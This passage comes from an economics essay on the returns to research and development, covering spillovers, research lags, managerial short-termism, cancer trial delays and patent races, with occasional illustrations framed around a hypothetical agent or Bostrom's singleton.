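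A calculation of the return on research across the whole economy includes the cost of every failed project. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine a country that does no research for one year and then resumes the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending but reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so its income from then on is lower by one year's growth.

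Let x/y be the share of income that the country spends on research, g its yearly growth in income per person, and r the discount rate. A permanent gain of g is worth g/r today, so the average benefit per dollar of research is

(g/r) / (x/y).

The United States has spent about 2.7 percent of its income on R&D and grown by about 1.8 percent a year. Each dollar of research has therefore added about 67 cents (1.8/2.7) to annual income, permanently. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that added income has a present value of $13.30. The internal rate of return is 67 percent.

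This baseline assumes that research pays off immediately and that all growth comes from research. Jones and Summers then relax these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 | 67% |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | $9.60 | 20% |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.90 | 11% |
| A third of growth comes from more capital per worker | $8.90 | 44% |
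| Costs include businesses' net investment in equipment and buildings | $5.30 | 27% |
| Costs include all the investment that raises capital per worker | $4.00 | 20% |

The two figures for delay are conservative because Jones and Summers discount the waiting time at a higher rate than the benefits. With a 5 percent discount rate for both, research with a 20-year delay would still return about $7 per dollar.

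The corrections for capital matter because many inventions are useless until someone builds them. A new chip design doesn't help a firm until it buys machines that contain the chip. The baseline also omits the cost of start-ups, but American venture capital has averaged less than 0.3 percent of GDP since 1995, so including all of it lowers the baseline only to about $12.

Some growth may also cost nothing, as when workers find better ways to do their jobs without planned research. Jones and Summers mention a Swedish ironworks whose productivity rose without apparent investment. If half of all growth were free, every benefit-per-dollar figure in the table would halve.

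Other corrections raise the estimate. Official statistics probably understate growth, because they don't fully capture improvements in quality. If true growth is 0.65 percentage points higher, the baseline rises to $18.10. Counting the value of longer lives or the benefits to other countries would also raise it.

Jones and Summers conclude that it is hard to get an average return below $4 per dollar, and that the return could exceed $20. The estimate falls below $4 if too many unfavorable assumptions are combined. If research needs all of the capital investment and half of growth is free, the return is only $2, which would still be a good investment at a 5 percent discount rate. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives a similar range for current use, £5 to £20 per pound.

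The method doesn't show which research produced the growth. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that it gives one average for all R&D, without showing whether government research does better or worse.

### What inventors earn and what everyone gains

The private return is what an organization gets back from research it pays for, and the social return also includes what everyone else gains. Hall and colleagues conclude that private returns in rich countries were most likely between 20 and 30 percent. Frontier Economics' *Rate of Return to Investment in R&D* (2023), a review for the British government, found an average of 14 percent after correcting for selective publication. The consultancy considers about 20 percent defensible, because most studies miss delayed benefits. Individual estimates ranged from minus 55 to plus 231 percent.

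Social returns are usually much higher than private returns. The economist Edwin Mansfield and others studied 17 industrial innovations in 1977 and found a median private return of about 25 percent and a median social return of about 56 percent. A later study of 20 innovations found a private return of 27 percent and a social return of 99 percent.

It is hard to measure how one firm's research affects other firms, because it can help them with new ideas or hurt them by taking their customers. In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects by measuring how similar firms were in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the products they sold. Research by firms with similar technology raised a firm's productivity, while research by firms with similar products lowered its market value. To check that research was the cause, they used changes in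 tax credits that made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They estimated a private return of 21 percent and a social return of 55 percent.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and estimated a private return of 14 percent and a social return of 58 percent. The ratio of about four to one is higher than in the earlier study, mostly because the private estimate is lower. Private returns may not have fallen, since the newer study covers 1,985 firms instead of 705 and the added firms are smaller on average. Frontier Economics regards the evidence on spillovers as weak and suggests assuming that social returns are only twice private returns.

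*The value of public R&D* (2025), from Britain's science ministry, DSIT, estimates that each £1 of public civil research brings £8 in net benefits. Less than half of this comes from the direct effect on productivity. DSIT assumes that £1 raises private-sector output by 40p a year, starting after six years and then shrinking by 5 percent a year. At the government's 3.5 percent discount rate, this is worth about £3.80. Most of the rest comes from private research that the public money attracts.

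Private returns are lower than social returns largely because others can copy or build on an invention. Private returns are the better guide for an agent with rivals. Bostrom's singleton would be closer to earning the social return, but only if it cared about everything the research improved.

### From experiment to product

Firms usually turn their own R&D into products within a few years. In a 1982 survey, 45 percent of companies reported one to two years between the start of development and a product's introduction, 40 percent reported two to five years, and 5 percent reported longer. The effects on growth take longer to build up. A 1971 study of manufacturing industries found that these effects began in the second year after the spending and kept rising until at least the ninth.

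Basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular application in view, takes longer to produce returns. Jones and Summers cite a 1990 finding by the economist J. D. Adams that the lag between academic research and higher productivity in related industries was about 20 years. Hall and colleagues, in the same study, give a lag of 10 to 30 years for spillovers from basic research.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the delay another way in 2017, by tracing the scientific papers that American patents cite. On average, inventors applied for a patent six years after the papers it cited directly were published. By following chains of citations, they found that even basic research linked only indirectly to patents began to contribute to them within 20 years. These figures don't include the time it takes to turn a patent into a product. Because the method starts from patents,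 it also leaves out papers that never led to one.

In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, business productivity did not clearly rise until 8 to 15 years after a change in the research budget. Part of that delay was the time it took to spend the money. Research spending hardly changed for the first year and a half and peaked after about six years, so the lag between the research itself and the rise in productivity was probably shorter.

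| Type of research | Approximate lag | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| R&D by firms | 1 to 5 years to a first product | 14 to 30% private, 55 to 58% social |
| British civil public research | 6 years | 40% a year |
| American nondefense government research | 8 to 15 years from the budget decision | 140 to 210% a year |
| American defense research | No clear effect within 15 years | Inconclusive |
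| Academic and basic research | 10 to 30 years | No reliable figure for the whole return |
| All American R&D | 6.5 years on average | 20% internal rate of return |

The last row is Jones and Summers's average. About 63 percent of American R&D spending goes to developing products, 20 percent to applied research and 17 percent to basic research, and they assign lags of 3, 6 and 20 years respectively. DSIT found no consensus on lags, and chose six years for public research and two for private research partly to match its other estimates.

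The returns in the table don't show that slow research is better than fast research, because they come from different methods and countries, and the figures for government research include benefits to all businesses. However, Hall and colleagues report that firms generally earn more on basic research than on applied work. They suggest that the higher return may be a reward for the greater risk of long projects.

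### A 20-year lag at three discount rates

Jones and Summers's formula also shows how the same research looks to agents with different degrees of patience. If the benefits start after D years, a dollar of research is worth

(g/r) / (x/y) × e^(−(r − g)D).

The exponent contains r − g instead of r because the economy that will use the invention keeps growing during the wait. With the American figures for growth and research spending, the benefits per dollar are:

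| Discount rate | No lag | 6.5-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $22.20 | $20.60 | $17.50 |
| 10% | $6.70 | $3.90 | $1.30 |
| 20% | $3.30 | $1.00 | $0.09 |

A 20-year lag hardly matters at a discount rate of 3 percent, but at 10 percent it turns an excellent investment into a marginal one. At 20 percent, research with an average lag only just breaks even, and research with a 20-year lag would have to be more than eleven times as productive as average American R&D to do so. A 20 percent hazard rate has the same effect, unless someone else would go on using the invention.

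An agent whose needs don't grow has a weaker case for slow research. If a dollar of research returns a flat 67 cents a year starting in 20 years, those returns are worth $12.20 today at a discount rate of 3 percent, 90 cents at 10 percent and 6 cents at 20 percent. At 10 percent, the research therefore pays only if the agent will have more use for the invention later.

Shorter lags would help impatient agents most, and faster thinking by AI systems might shorten some of them. Cutting the lag from 20 years to 6.5 makes research 18 percent more valuable at a 3 percent discount rate, but about twelve times as valuable at 20 percent.

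### Are new ideas getting harder to find?

These averages come from past research, and later discoveries may cost more. Jones and Summers cite several studies, including one by Bloom and others in 2020, which found that researchers have had to put in more and more effort to keep productivity growing at a constant rate. A common model of this is

g = c × A^(θ−1) × L^σ,

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and c a constant. If θ is below 1, each further percentage gain becomes harder as technology advances. If σ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.

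Growth then stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number rises at a rate n, growth settles at σn/(1 − θ). Jones and Summers use n = 2 percent, which gives the American growth rate of 1.8 percent if, for example, θ is 0 and σ is 0.9. Under these assumptions, the number of researchers doubles every 35 years while growth stays the same, so growth per researcher halves.

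The return on research spending need not fall with it. A gain of 1.8 percent is worth more in a bigger economy, so the benefit per dollar stays the same as long as research takes the same share of income. This fits Frontier Economics' finding that average returns do not seem to have changed over the past four decades. Lucking and colleagues also found that spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s.

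An agent with a goal of fixed size doesn't get this compensation. If it takes twice as many researchers to lower the cost of a unit by 1 percent, the agent has to want about twice as many units before the research pays for itself. Falling research productivity is therefore a bigger problem for an agent that wants a million paperclips than for one whose operations grow with its technology.

Ideas may not be becoming scarce in every field. New tools such as calculus and computers make later discoveries easier. The economist Michael Kremer's work on growth over the very long run suggests that θ is between 0.1 and 0.4, which means that progress helps further research somewhat. Jones and Summers doubt that this necessarily holds today, but they also argue that if good ideas had nearly run out, studies of tax credits and NIH grants would not find such high returns on additional research.

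Extra research would be worthwhile for a patient society even if returns diminished steeply. In the least favorable case that Jones and Summers calculate, doubling the number of researchers yields only 17 percent more innovation. Because each discovery also makes later ones easier, one more dollar of research still brings $3.70 in benefits at a 5 percent discount rate, compared with $13.30 for the average dollar.

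### The next project

An agent should not expect its next project to earn the average return on past human research. DSIT does not apply its £8 figure to individual programs, because their effects differ so much in scale. Jones and Summers describe a study of a leading venture capital firm whose partners scored start-ups before investing in them. The scores barely predicted how much each start-up would later earn.

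A few projects can account for most of the total return. Suppose 100 projects cost $1 million each. One brings in $400 million, ten bring in $10 million each, and the other 89 bring in nothing. The average return is $5 per dollar spent, close to Jones and Summers's conservative estimate, but the typical project loses everything. Without the most successful project, the other 99 would barely cover their costs. An agent that can afford only ten projects, and can't predict which will succeed, has a 90 percent chance of missing the most successful one.

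Many of the benefits of research go to goals other than the one it was meant for. In a 2019 study of NIH funding that Jones and Summers describe, an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private firms, half of them for diseases other than the one funded. An agent that cared only about the funded disease would therefore count only about half of these patents as benefits.

An agent with a small goal may be unable to use the rare big success. If its goal would cost $80 million with existing means, the 100 projects in the example could save it at most $80 million. The projects cost $100 million in total, so the agent would lose at least $20 million by paying for them, even though they return $5 per dollar on average.

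## What happens to research when managers have short horizons

An agent that considers only the next few years should turn down much of the research that a patient agent would accept. Company managers offer a real-world test of this, because their horizons differ for reasons that may have little to do with the quality of the research. For example, one chief executive may retire next year and another in ten years.

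Accounting rules give managers an extra reason to cut research. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, explains that American companies must subtract R&D from profit immediately but spread the cost of equipment over several years. A $10 million machine that lasts ten years lowers this year's profit by about $1 million, while $10 million of research lowers it by the full $10 million. If the research takes eight years to pay off, the manager who approved it may have left by then. R&D averages about 60 percent of profit in Terry's data, so cutting it can improve a bad year's results.

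### Managers who are about to leave

Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive Compensation and Horizon Incentives*, studied companies in industries that do a lot of R&D. Chief executives spent less on R&D in their final years in office, though those who owned more of the company's stock cut it less. The executives did not cut investment whose cost the company could spread over later years, and poor performance did not seem to explain the R&D cuts. Both findings suggest that the executives wanted to raise reported profit.

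Fixed-term contracts give managers a clearer end date. A study described in strategy+business found that investment was 8 percent lower in the second-to-last year of a contract than in the year before, and another 9 percent lower in the last year. The study covered spending on buildings and equipment as well as R&D.

Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected a similar decline but found that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's last years. Boards may be preventing cuts. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that R&D spending is public, so a board can see when a departing executive reduces it. It cites a 2004 study by Cheng, which found that boards' pay committees adjust executives' pay near retirement to discourage such cuts. A manager's short horizon therefore matters less if someone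 with a longer horizon sets the manager's pay.

### Earnings targets and share sales

Many managers say they would give up long-term value for short-term results. In 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of about 400 financial executives. Around 90 percent felt pressure to meet short-term profit targets, and 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like R&D, advertising and maintenance to meet one. Almost half would reject a project with a positive net present value if accepting it meant missing analysts' profit forecasts. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers don't show how much research the executives actually cut.

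Bushee (1998), in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, studied companies that could avoid a fall in earnings by cutting R&D. They were less likely to cut it when institutions such as pension funds owned more of their stock, perhaps because these owners could judge research for themselves. But cuts were more likely when many of a company's owners were institutions that traded often and bought shares whose price had recently risen.

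Terry compared companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts with companies that just missed them, using about 11,000 yearly results from around 1,500 American companies between 1990 and 2018. R&D growth was 4.4 percentage points lower at the companies that just met their forecasts, and growth in new patents over the next four years was 23 percent lower. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference, as expected if managers were cutting whatever raised profit fastest. Top managers whose companies just met the forecast earned 3.6 percent more and were less likely to leave the next year. Terry does not treat these differences as effects of meeting a target, since managers partly choose whether they meet it.

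Researchers can identify cause and effect more easily when something set years earlier shortens a manager's horizon. Companies often pay chief executives in shares and options that they can't sell or use until a certain date, when the awards "vest". Edmans, Fang and Lewellen examined 26,724 quarterly records from American companies between 2006 and 2010 in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2016). Most vesting dates were set by grants made several years before, so they probably had little to do with the company's opportunities when the awards vested.

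When one standard deviation more equity vested in a quarter, chief executives sold about $140,000 more stock that quarter, and growth in R&D and net capital investment fell by 0.2 percent of the company's assets at a yearly rate. That is about 11 percent of average investment, or $1.8 million a year for a company of median size. Edmans and colleagues note that chief executives had, on average, about seven times as much stock and options still to vest, which limited how much long-term damage they would want to do.

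### Companies with and without a stock market listing

If pressure from shareholders shortens managers' horizons, private companies should invest more than similar listed ones. In a 2015 study of American companies, John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that the listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices were most sensitive to earnings news. But they mainly measured investment in fixed assets, so the study is only indirect evidence about research.

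Shai Bernstein studied innovation directly in a paper published the same year. He compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so but withdrew, using swings in the stock market shortly after filing to separate the effect of a listing from differences between the companies. Going public did not reduce the number of patents, but their quality, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40 percent. Some of the best inventors left, while the newly listed companies hired others and bought more technology from outside. A listing therefore seems to have changed how companies obtained new technology more than how much they wanted it. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, point out that Bernstein had no direct measure of how long the research took to reach the market.

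### Cancer trials and the time patients live

Budish and colleagues found such a measure in cancer research. Regulators usually approve a new cancer drug only after it has been shown to lengthen patients' lives, which takes longer if the patients would have lived a long time anyway. In 2011, researchers published the results of two prostate cancer trials. A private company paid for a trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread, which followed patients for about a year and took 3 years in all. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for a trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread, which followed patients for about nine years and took 18 years in all.

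Budish and colleagues matched American survival records with a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. They divided cancers into 201 groups by type and stage, such as lung cancer that has spread. Cancers that had spread had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent and almost 12,000 trials, compared with about 70 percent and about 6,000 trials for cancers that had not spread. Around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials, and the difference was slightly larger after adjusting for the number of patients.

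This pattern might instead arise because early cancers are scientifically harder to treat or because their patients want new drugs less. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukemias and lymphomas, for which regulators often accept improved blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works. Trials of these cancers can therefore be short even if patients live for many years. Among these cancers, higher survival was not associated with fewer trials. When survival was so low that trials would be short anyway, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers simply offer better opportunities. From the comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the delay by one year raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

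But even a funder that doesn't mind waiting has some reason to prefer quick projects, because they help patients sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private trials. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer public trials and 13 percent fewer private ones. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were public. No company had developed a cancer-prevention drug entirely on its own without using a quicker measure of success. Of the six approved drugs, four relied on such measures and two on publicly funded trials.

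### Impatience or patents?

Companies could avoid slow trials because they are impatient, or because their patents would run out too soon. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies normally apply before trials begin. Budish and colleagues separate the two causes with a simple model. Suppose a drug takes t years to reach the market. Leaving aside failure and obsolescence, its value to society, in discounted years of use, is

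d^t / (1 − d),

where d is society's yearly discount factor. The company earns profits only until the patent expires, so its discounted years of profit are

(f^t − f^20) / (1 − f),

where f is the company's own discount factor. An impatient company has an f lower than d. The table uses a d of 0.95 and, for the impatient company, an f of 0.90.

| | 3-year delay | 18-year delay | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
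| Society | 17.1 years | 7.9 years | 54% |
| Patient company with a 20-year patent | 10.0 years | 0.8 years | 92% |
| Impatient company whose patent never expires | 7.3 years | 1.5 years | 79% |
| Impatient company with a 20-year patent | 6.1 years | 0.3 years | 95% |

Either cause alone makes the longer project much less attractive to the company than to society, so the cancer data don't show how much of the pattern comes from impatience. Budish and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that private research is biased against long projects.

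If policy changed so that the 20-year patent began when the drug went on sale, the patient company's figures would be 11.0 and 5.1 years, the same 54 percent fall as for society. But the impatient company's would still fall by 79 percent. Finding valid ways to measure success earlier would help in both cases because it would shorten the delay.

Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss would be $89 billion, with a range of $7 billion to $172 billion. This loss comes from slow trials in general, and some of it would remain even if companies were perfectly patient and patents never expired.

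### Could the cuts be good for the company?

When a manager with a short horizon cuts research, that research may not have been worth doing. Managers often enjoy running a large research program, so they may spend more on it than the owners would like. Pressure to meet profit targets could correct this overspending. Showing that incentives changed what a manager did therefore doesn't show that the change reduced the company's long-term value. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, considers this a basic difficulty in the field.

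Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found no improvement in costs relative to sales and no change in sales growth when shares vested, so the investment cuts do not seem to have been part of a general effort to reduce waste. The cuts tended to be smaller at companies with several large shareholders, who have more reason to study a company's long-term prospects, and at those with younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect. These findings count somewhat against the idea that the cuts were good for the company, but the evidence is indirect.

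In Terry's model, managers like research for its own sake, and boards penalize them for missing profit targets. The penalty makes research about 2.4 percent more expensive from a manager's point of view and raises the value of the average company by a little over 1 percent. But the social return on research is higher than the private return, so society loses more from the forgone research than the owners gain. Terry estimates that the pressure to meet targets lowers economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, from a baseline of 2 percent. Different versions of the model give between 0.02 and 0.06 points, while Terry's 2017 draft gave 0.1.

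The estimated gain to companies is less informative than it seems, because the model rules out a loss in their value. It assumes that boards choose whatever amount of pressure maximizes the value of their companies, including none. The estimated loss of growth depends partly on the same assumption.

### Rising research spending and high share prices

If short horizons were badly damaging research, the damage might be visible in total R&D spending. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* notes that companies' R&D spending rose from about $31 billion in 1980 to a record high. It also cites the economist Steven Kaplan, who observed in 2017 that share prices were very high relative to earnings. At a price of 25 times earnings, this year's profit is only 4 percent of what an investor pays, so most of the price must reflect profits expected later. Kaplan also argued that critics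 had complained about short-termism for decades, long enough for the damage they predicted to show up in profits, but profits were near record levels.

The law professor Mark Roe is similarly doubtful in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018). He argues that if stock markets were the main problem, investment should have fallen more in the United States than in rich countries that rely less on stock markets, and research spending should have declined. He found that neither had happened. Some of the most valuable American companies also invest heavily in projects that take years to pay off. Amazon, for example, did not report a full-year profit until 2003, more than six years after it went public.

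These arguments count against the claim that short-termism has crippled American research, but not against a smaller effect. Research spending can rise while remaining lower than it would have been with more patient managers, and a loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth would be too small to see in the national totals. Budish and colleagues found that companies choose faster projects over slower ones, and total spending doesn't show whether that is happening.

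### The dispute over quarterly reports

In 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting listed companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. Supporters often argue that less frequent reports would let managers plan further ahead. Keep It Quarterly, a group campaigning against the proposal, says in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that more than 200,000 people sent comments and 99 percent opposed it. These commenters are not a representative sample, but Cohn (2026) reports in *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll* that most investors surveyed also preferred quarterly reports.

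The main objections concern information. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) describes warnings from three professional bodies that the change would leave some investors less well informed than others and raise costs for financial advisers and their clients. *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* (Persson, 2026) adds that giving companies more options could make their reports less standardized. In early October, when the change was still only a proposal, *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* (Zach, 2026) said that no proposed federal rule had ever met with so much opposition.

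Evidence on whether frequent reporting reduces investment is mixed. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found that investment fell considerably when American companies moved from yearly to twice-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. But Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found that Britain's 2007 requirement for more frequent reports had no material effect on investment. Few companies stopped reporting quarterly at first after Britain dropped the requirement in 2014, so ending it could do little to lengthen managers' horizons.

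The 2026 proposal would also leave some of the incentives described above in place. Terry's comparison uses full-year profits, which companies would still report and analysts would still forecast. Chief executives' shares would still vest on particular dates.

### Selling the future

In most of these studies, short horizons reduce research or investment by between a few percent and about a tenth. We would expect a much larger reduction if managers cared only about profits during their own time in office, because a manager with two years left would have no reason to fund research that took ten.

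Managers who own shares have more reason to fund such research, because the share price can rise now on profits expected after they leave. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research that will be worth $300 million in ten years. If investors expect the full $300 million and discount it at 7 percent, the research is worth about $152 million today, so the company's value rises by $52 million. A chief executive who sells shares next year benefits from that rise. But if investors expect only $150 million, the company's value falls by $24 million. The project raises the share price only if investors expect more than about two-thirds of the $300 million.

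How far markets lengthen a manager's horizon therefore depends on how well investors can judge unfinished research and how much they care about later profits. In *Do Institutional Investors Prefer Near-Term Earnings Over Long-Run Value?*, Bushee finds that when frequent traders own much of a company, near-term earnings count too much in its share price and later earnings too little. He finds no such mispricing when banks own much of the company. *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value* studies companies that joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. Those that gained more short-term investors cut long-term investment and reported higher earnings. Their share prices rose at first but later fell back, which suggests that investors took some time to recognize the harm the cuts had done.

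A buyer can make an even bigger difference to a single agent with a short deadline. In the earlier example, research costs $6,000, takes five years and then saves $3,000 a year. An agent that needs its returns within four years gets nothing from it. But suppose the agent could sell the unfinished project after four years to a buyer who would complete it at no further cost, use the invention forever, and discount at 5 percent. The buyer should pay up to about $57,000. Even if the agent discounted at 20 percent, a sale at that price would be worth more than $25,000 to it today, so it should start the research.

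Selling the future profits of research only works if the buyer can keep them. A company can't do this with a drug whose patent will expire before trials end, which may be why private companies ran almost none of the cancer trials that lasted more than 20 years. It also requires a buyer, so an agent with no one to trade with, such as Bostrom's singleton, would have to rely on its own patience.

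## Rivals, copying and races to invent

A company can sell the future profits of its research only if rivals won't take those profits by copying the invention. Copying weakens an agent's reason to do research, but rivals can also strengthen it, because an agent that doesn't invent may lose out to one that does.

### Letting someone else pay

Appropriability is how much of an invention's benefit its inventor can keep. In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that firms do too little basic research because they can keep so little of the benefit. In his later *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he explains that basic research makes other inventions possible, often many of them, but nobody can predict which. He also corrects one of his earlier points by noting that firms have sometimes managed to patent basic results.

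*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) applied similar reasoning to invention in general. Information is so cheap to copy that everyone who can use it should have it for free, but then nobody would pay the inventor. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it.

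Patents only partly solve this. Suppose someone discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. In principle, the discoverer should collect a fee from everyone who uses the metal for that reason, and from everyone who tests similar metals because of the discovery. Arrow thought a law covering all this would need to be "unimaginably complex and subtle". He expected firms to underinvest most in basic research, which is useful only as an input to other research.

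Copying can stop research that would pay. Suppose, as before, that research costs $6,000 and saves $6 per unit. Two agents want 1,500 units each, so each would save $9,000, and either can copy the other's invention for free.

| | The other agent invents | The other agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| This agent invents | Gains $3,000 | Gains $3,000 |
| This agent does not | Gains $9,000 | Gains nothing |

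Research is worthwhile for either agent alone, but each would prefer the other to do it. Suppose both can start whenever they like and discount at 10 percent a year. Waiting another year costs an agent about $300, which is 10 percent of the $3,000 it would gain by starting now. If the other agent starts first, the one that waited gains an extra $6,000. Waiting and starting are therefore equally good when the other agent has a 5 percent chance per year of starting. If both agents start with that probability, the invention takes ten years to arrive on average. At a discount rate of 1 percent, it takes a hundred years, because patient agents lose less by waiting.

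*Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2008) describes a similar problem in a model where firms have private information about which projects are promising. If firms can copy each other's successes and all follow the same strategy, they always delay some experiments, although the best plan for the group has no delay.

With a patent, the inventor could charge the other agent $5,000. The inventor would then gain $8,000 in total and the other agent $4,000, so each would want to invent first instead of waiting for the other to invent, which may start a race.

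### How firms protect inventions

In practice, firms rely heavily on protection other than patents. Richard Levin and his colleagues published a survey of American research managers in 1987, and Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh published another in 2000. In both surveys, managers in most industries considered patents less effective than being first to market. Managers in the later survey also rated secrecy highly. Patents were more important for drugs, which is one reason to be careful about applying evidence from drug research to other inventions.

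Copying also has costs. Cohen and Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm must do its own research to understand and use what others discover. Gilbert (2006) notes in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that some technologies are so specialized that a new user needs extensive teaching from someone who already knows them. If copying cost $2,000 in the example, waiting would be less attractive and the average delay would fall from ten years to under seven. An agent might also do some research partly so that it can copy what others invent.

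### Replacing a method that already works

Arrow also asked whether a monopolist, a company with no competitors, has more reason to invent than someone outside the industry. To keep the comparison simple, he assumed the inventor could collect royalties from everyone who used the invention.

Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product when the price is p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, selling 20 units and making $400. If many firms compete, the price falls to $60, and they sell 40 units in total and make no profit. Now suppose someone invents a cheaper way to make the product.

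| Unit cost with the new method | Monopolist's gain from inventing it | Gain to an inventor who licenses it to competing firms | Gain to everyone if the method were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $225 | $400 | $450 |
| $40 | $500 | $800 | $1,000 |
| $10 | $1,625 | $2,025 | $3,250 |

At a new cost of $10, for example, either inventor would charge $55 and earn $2,025. But the monopolist was already earning $400, so it gains only $1,625. Economists call this the replacement effect. With smaller improvements, the monopolist also gains less because it makes fewer units. Arrow proved that the outside inventor has more incentive to invent, whatever the reduction in cost, though even the outsider earns less than the invention could be worth to society. The difference is largest for major inventions.

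The result is not fully general. Arrow acknowledges that a monopolist may find it easier to keep others from copying its invention. Gilbert points out that new products can differ from cheaper production methods, because a monopolist may earn more by selling the old and new versions to different customers than a newcomer could earn from the new version alone.

The replacement effect also doesn't apply directly to Bostrom's singleton. A monopolist limits production to keep its price high, but an agent that makes things for its own use has no such reason to limit production. If it wants 40 units and a new method cuts the cost of each by $20, it saves the full $800.

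### A race with one winner

Suppose several agents are looking for the same invention. The first to find it gets a prize worth V, and the others get nothing. Each agent spends x at the start, which gives it a discovery rate of h(x), the yearly chance of finding the invention if nobody has found it yet. If its rivals have a combined rate of a and it discounts at rate r, its expected gain is

V × h(x) / (r + a + h(x)) − x.

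This is essentially the model in *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), which describes the prize as a permanent income whose value on the day of discovery is V. The rivals' rate adds to the discount rate, as the risk of shutdown does, because a rival's success ends the agent's chance of winning.

Say the prize is worth $96 million, the discount rate is 10 percent, and h(x) is 0.1 × √x, with x in millions of dollars. Spending $1 million then gives a discovery rate of 10 percent a year, and spending $9 million gives 30 percent. If s stands for √x, the expected gain of an agent with no rivals is 96s / (1 + s) − s². It is highest when

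96 / (1 + s)² = 2s,

so s is 3 and the agent spends $9 million.

With an identical rival, each agent chooses the best s given what the other spends. The condition becomes

96 × (1 + s) / (1 + 2s)² = 2s,

which gives an s of about 3.44, or $11.8 million each. If the two agents instead cooperated to make their combined gain as large as possible, the condition would be

96 / (1 + 2s)² = 2s,

and each would spend only $3.9 million.

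| | Spending per agent | Total spending | Average time to discovery | Combined net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | $9.0 million | $9.0 million | 3.3 years | $63.0 million |
| Two agents cooperating | $3.9 million | $7.8 million | 2.5 years | $68.8 million |
| Two agents racing | $11.8 million | $23.6 million | 1.5 years | $60.2 million |
| Ten agents racing | $4.1 million | $41.4 million | 0.5 years | $50.1 million |

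The two racers spend three times as much as they would if they cooperated. They make the discovery about a year sooner, but for them this isn't worth the extra cost. Each overspends because its spending also improves its chance of beating the other, which adds nothing to their combined gain. *On the Direction of Innovation* gives the same explanation for why such races attract too many entrants.

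Discovering an invention earlier can justify the duplicated work of a race if the invention is worth far more to the public than to the winner, as is often the case.

Loury shows that once there are at least two agents, adding more makes each spend less, though discovery still comes sooner. This depends on paying the whole cost in advance. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assume instead that an agent pays a fixed cost F at the start and then x a year until somebody succeeds. Its expected gain is

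(V × h(x) − x) / (r + a + h(x)) − F.

More rivals now make each agent spend more. They reduce its chance of winning, but they also shorten the time it has to keep paying. With the same numbers, a lone agent would spend $5.1 million a year, each of two racers $12.0 million, and each of ten racers $20.7 million. Rivals may therefore discourage an agent from building an expensive laboratory but encourage an agent that already has one to spend more on running it.

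Neither model lets an agent get ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that past research in such models has no effect on the chance of discovery today. If progress accumulates and involves little luck, even a small lead can make everyone else give up. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that stays in front by blocking the wind of the boats behind. But when luck matters more, a leader may rely on what it already knows and cut its spending while the follower works harder to catch up, as sometimes happens in simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski.

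### When the leader has more to lose

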